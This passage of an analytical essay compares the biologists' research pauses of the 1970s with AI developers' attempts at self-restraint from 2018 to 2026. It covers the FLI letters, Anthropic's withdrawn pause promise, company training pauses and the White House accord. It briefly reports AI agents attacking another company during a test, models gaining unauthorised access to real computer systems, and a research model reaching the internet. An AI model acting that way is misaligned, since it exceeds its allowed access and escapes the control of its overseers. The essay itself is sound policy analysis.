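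*The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing* (Gregorowius, Biller-Andorno and Deplazes-Zemp, 2017) interprets the history more favourably and argues that self-regulation together with public deliberation can lead to regulation. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that the approach won scientists freedom in the short run but eventually produced "reactive distrust". Both may be partly right, because the 1975 meeting alerted people to a problem but then gave them little part in solving it.

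Biologists' restraint also depended on their circumstances. David Baltimore helped write the 1975 containment rules and later chaired two international summits on human genome editing. But in April 2019, according to Hurlbut's slides, he said that scientists needed to be able to adapt in such a fast-moving field, and that "to make rules is probably not a good idea".

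## What the field did as AI grew more capable, 2018 to 2026

The years after 2017 test both explanations. If AI researchers did not agree to a pause because their field had nothing to pause, developers should have started to postpone dangerous work once they could identify it. If the field governed itself weakly, then even after the hazards became clear, its pauses should have stayed partial (leaving out much of the dangerous work), unilateral (binding only one company) or reversible (ending whenever that company chose).

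Both explanations are consistent with a company naming a hazard and stopping work on its own. Developers who name a hazard and carry on are evidence against the idea that a pause lacked only a specific target. If rival companies kept to a shared pause even though each lost something by it, that would be evidence against the idea that the field governs itself weakly.

A narrow research pause is not necessarily a weak one. The biologists' pause of 1974 covered only two types of experiment, and any laboratory could have abandoned it. It was strong because, as far as anyone knows, competing laboratories all observed it.

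### From Principle 20 to a call for a pause

In 2018, the California legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in a resolution that reproduced all 23. Such a resolution is not legally binding, so developers in California did not have to change anything.

The Future of Life Institute later treated the principles as a standard that developers had failed to meet. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, quoted Principle 20, which calls for managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and said this was not happening. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

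This request was far more specific than the principle behind it. FLI wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The main gap was the lack of a measure for "more powerful than GPT-4". As precedents, FLI listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics, but not recombinant DNA.

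No leading laboratory appears to have complied with FLI's 2023 request for a public pause. When Anthropic disclosed a temporary training pause on 31 August 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that it was the second leading laboratory to disclose one, after OpenAI earlier that month. A company might have paused secretly in 2023, but that would not have met FLI's request.

According to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company who supported the letter. He founded a new AI company, xAI, the same year. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both given opening talks at the 2017 conference, also supported it. The guide notes that leaders of AI laboratories had agreed to the 2017 principles. They could endorse "commensurate care" and still decline the first concrete demand that FLI based on it, because the principle did not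 specify how much care was enough.

Dario Amodei, who attended the 2017 conference as an OpenAI researcher and now runs Anthropic, thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying them to make later systems safe with studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

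Amodei's argument is a better reason to doubt that six months would have produced much alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as people intend, than to doubt that the time would have been useful at all. If he is right, the refusals of 2023 fit the view that there was still nothing in AI to pause. But FLI had proposed that experts use the time to write protocols and set up audits, which they could have done while the models were still fairly harmless. The biologists had also paused before they could study their hazards properly.

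### A prohibition and a withdrawn promise

In October 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. These conditions make the prohibition a pause by the definition used for the biologists' agreements, though nobody knows how long it would last. FLI named no body to decide when the conditions were met.

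The statement somewhat resembles draft 11A, the prohibition left out of the principles published in 2017. By late 2026, FLI's page showed 134,015 signatures. Most signatories did not run an AI laboratory, so their support is weak evidence of how the field governs itself.

Anthropic's policy is better evidence. In 2023 the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. This was close to the promise the 2017 organisers could have sought from the laboratories. The policy made it easier to decide what to pause, because the company could set thresholds and test its models against them.

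Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers were only waiting to identify a specific hazard before pausing. Anthropic had made the promise when keeping it required little sacrifice, and withdrew it as its models became more capable. The new condition matches the reasoning of a laboratory head who would hold back only if rivals did the same.

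### Companies that stopped work on their own

The first publicly announced training pauses came six months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability under OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both as reasons for slowing down.

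OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covered.

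Anthropic paused some of its work after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk tasks remained on hold until staff could review them or improve the monitoring.

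In April, before these incidents became public, Anthropic had also frozen changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, because new tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and put those back only after fixing them. Anthropic did not describe the freeze as a halt to training.

OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses, fixed what they found, and resumed on 1 October. The public learned of the restart on 23 October.

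Outside experts had some access to OpenAI, but they did not decide when training could resume. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems during a separate pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

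On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, a longer delay that no incident had prompted. Pretraining is the costly first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research continued and that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving.

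The table puts the same five questions to these pauses as to the biologists' agreements.

| Question | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which acts? | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Pretraining its next model |
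| Who is bound? | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Until when? | Two weeks for the models; more evidence of good behaviour for the large run | Until staff add monitoring and review risky tasks | Until OpenAI repairs its systems, which took 11 days | At least six weeks, and until Anthropic is satisfied |
| Who checks? | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What follows a breach? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

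The biologists' 1974 letter had no inspectors or penalties either. The clearest difference is that Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to stop, while each of these companies stopped only its own work.

The pauses are still the best evidence that developers will postpone work once they can name a hazard. Both companies stopped particular kinds of training or testing within weeks of an incident and accepted delays. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would use up about 12% to 23% of such a lead.

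Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical personal blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts, and notes that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had told investors about a delay of more than a month. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November, so customers may have noticed little.

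### A two-week rule on AI that improves AI

Amodei also announced an experiment directly relevant to Principle 22, which was adopted in 2017 and covers self-improving systems. After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that he suggested a law should initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

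Unlike Principle 22, the rule specifies an act and a period. It restricts what staff may do with a particular new model, so no one has to define recursive self-improvement. A defender of the 2017 participants could point to the difficulty of defining that term. The rule shows one way to avoid the difficulty, though the participants had no such models to write a rule about.

Safety, security and alignment research are exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. The imagined 2017 deferral would have had the same problem. Two weeks may also be too short to learn much about a new model. The experiment is therefore a modest step, but it limits a kind of work for which Principle 22 let each developer decide what counted as "strict" measures.

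### Attempts to slow down together

In July, before the August pauses, the companies' employees had called for a broader effort. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

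The page lists 1,171 signatories, while Willison (2026) counts 1,324. They included a large group of leading researchers, among them chief scientists and company founders, who were publicly raising the alarm about their own work, as Berg's committee had done. AI had no such group in 2017. But Berg and his colleagues agreed to stop their own work and asked other scientists to do the same, whereas the 2026 signatories asked a government to help create the means of slowing down later.

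OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. It wrote, in a statement thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved. He signed partly because the letter would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. The 2017 conference had helped create similar common knowledge about safety research, but by 2026 the discussion was about slowing AI development.

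Amodei proposed a fuller plan in September. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for its rivals.

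He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan was closer to the biologists' containment rules than to their pause, because work would continue under conditions. But the essay did not set out the standards or limits companies would have to meet, so it still lacked the detailed scale that made the 1975 rules usable.

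The main responses to Amodei's essay came from people who had been at Asilomar in 2017. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace AI and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though details remained to be settled. He linked it to his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body. On the 2017 panel, he had suggested that the most capable developers agree on safety protocols.

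| 2017 attendee | Post in January 2017 | Later role | Part in these events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Chief executive of Anthropic | Signed the staff letter and proposed the September plan |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Chief executive of OpenAI | Ran OpenAI during its pauses and promised to admit evaluators |
| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX | Head of SpaceXAI | Backed the 2023 letter and Amodei's plan |
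| Demis Hassabis | DeepMind | Leader of Google DeepMind | Backed Amodei's plan |
| Jack Clark | OpenAI | Co-founder of Anthropic | Signed the staff letter |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence | Signed the staff letter |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Head of AI safety and alignment at Google | Signed the staff letter |
| Jan Leike | Oxford and DeepMind | Anthropic | Signed the staff letter |

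Many of the people who could have made a joint promise in 2017 could therefore still make one in 2026. Several now said they wanted a slower pace, but no joint pause had begun by early December.

Competition is the usual explanation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do, although all would do better by holding back together. If the comparison is accurate, an agreement would need penalties as well as inspectors, because a company that knew its rivals had slowed down would still gain by racing.

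But the company heads describe a different problem. If they would prefer to slow down as long as everyone else did, they mainly need assurance that others are keeping the agreement, and evaluators with good access might provide it. Their public statements don't show which description is right, because a company that intended to race would also have reason to sound cooperative.

Amodei and Altman also disagreed about whether companies could legally coordinate. Amodei thought some useful forms of coordination would need government support, including waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Altman's reply that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start building confidence in their safety. Both can be right, since admitting evaluators carries much less legal risk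 than agreeing with a rival to delay a product.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the pursuit of profit, foreign competition and President Trump's opposition as further obstacles, and notes that the leading companies could in theory slow their own progress at any time. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leader may gain from rules that hold everyone in their current places, but this would not explain why Musk and Altman, whose companies were Anthropic's rivals, welcomed the plan.

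### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed a voluntary accord with Trump. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aimed for the board committees to meet by then to review compliance.

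Unlike the 2017 principles, the accord provides for checks and sets dates. Rival companies accepted it together, which is some evidence that the field can bind itself, although the government took part and the companies had reason to want its goodwill. But the accord doesn't postpone any work, whereas the biologists of 1974 named experiments to stop, though they appointed nobody to check. The auditors' value will depend on how precise the standards are and whether the companies publish bad results.

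Amodei did not think voluntary measures were enough. UA.News reports that in his November essay he called for federal law that would make all companies comply and let regulators block the release of a model they found too dangerous. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence could become. Such a limit might define what developers should not build, if they could agree on how to measure intelligence.

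### How the events score

| Event | AI had offered nothing to pause | The field governs itself weakly |
|---|---|---|
| California's resolution, 2018 | No bearing | No bearing |
| Laboratories ignore FLI's request, 2023 | Fits if the hazards were still too remote | Fits |
| FLI's superintelligence statement, 2025 | No bearing | Little bearing, since most signatories ran no laboratory |
| Anthropic withdraws its promise, February 2026 | Does not fit | Fits |
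| Staff letter, July 2026 | Fits poorly: researchers name a hazard but do not stop | Fits |
| Company pauses, August and September 2026 | Fits | Fits, since each company stopped alone |
| Amodei's plan and the answers, September 2026 | Fits in part: concern grew with the hazards | Fits so far, since no joint pause followed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Does not fit: the companies agree to checks but postpone nothing | Fits in part: it is voluntary, but rivals accept outside checks |
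| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Fits | Fits, though Anthropic accepted a cost without an incident |

Counting the rows that fit each explanation would be misleading, because several events fit both and some are closely connected. The withdrawn promise best distinguishes the two explanations. Anthropic had already named the circumstances in which it would stop, so it did not lack a target, and it made stopping depend on its lead over competitors. The pauses by individual companies are weaker evidence for the lack of a target than they first seem, because brief pauses that each company controls are also consistent with weak self-governance.

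Legal and political barriers, and rivals abroad, may partly explain why the field did not pause jointly. The biologists had no antitrust problem when they agreed to hold off on experiments, and their government did not oppose the pause. But these barriers cannot explain why Anthropic abandoned a promise about its own conduct. They also would not have stopped several companies from independently announcing similar pauses, each with a stated end condition and an outside evaluator to confirm when it was met.

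Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what a serious response would require. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that developers should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Even a joint pause of a few months would be far too short if Lifland is right. If Amodei is right, the lack of a general halt is not a failure of self-governance, which should instead be judged by whether developers accept common limits on particular work.

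The test is also unfinished. The biologists took about 13 months to go from asking for guidelines to asking for a pause. The December meeting on the accord came barely four months after the staff letter of July 2026, so the field could still agree on a pause about as quickly as the biologists did. The comparison is less favourable if the count starts with FLI's request of March 2023, more than three and a half years before the meeting.
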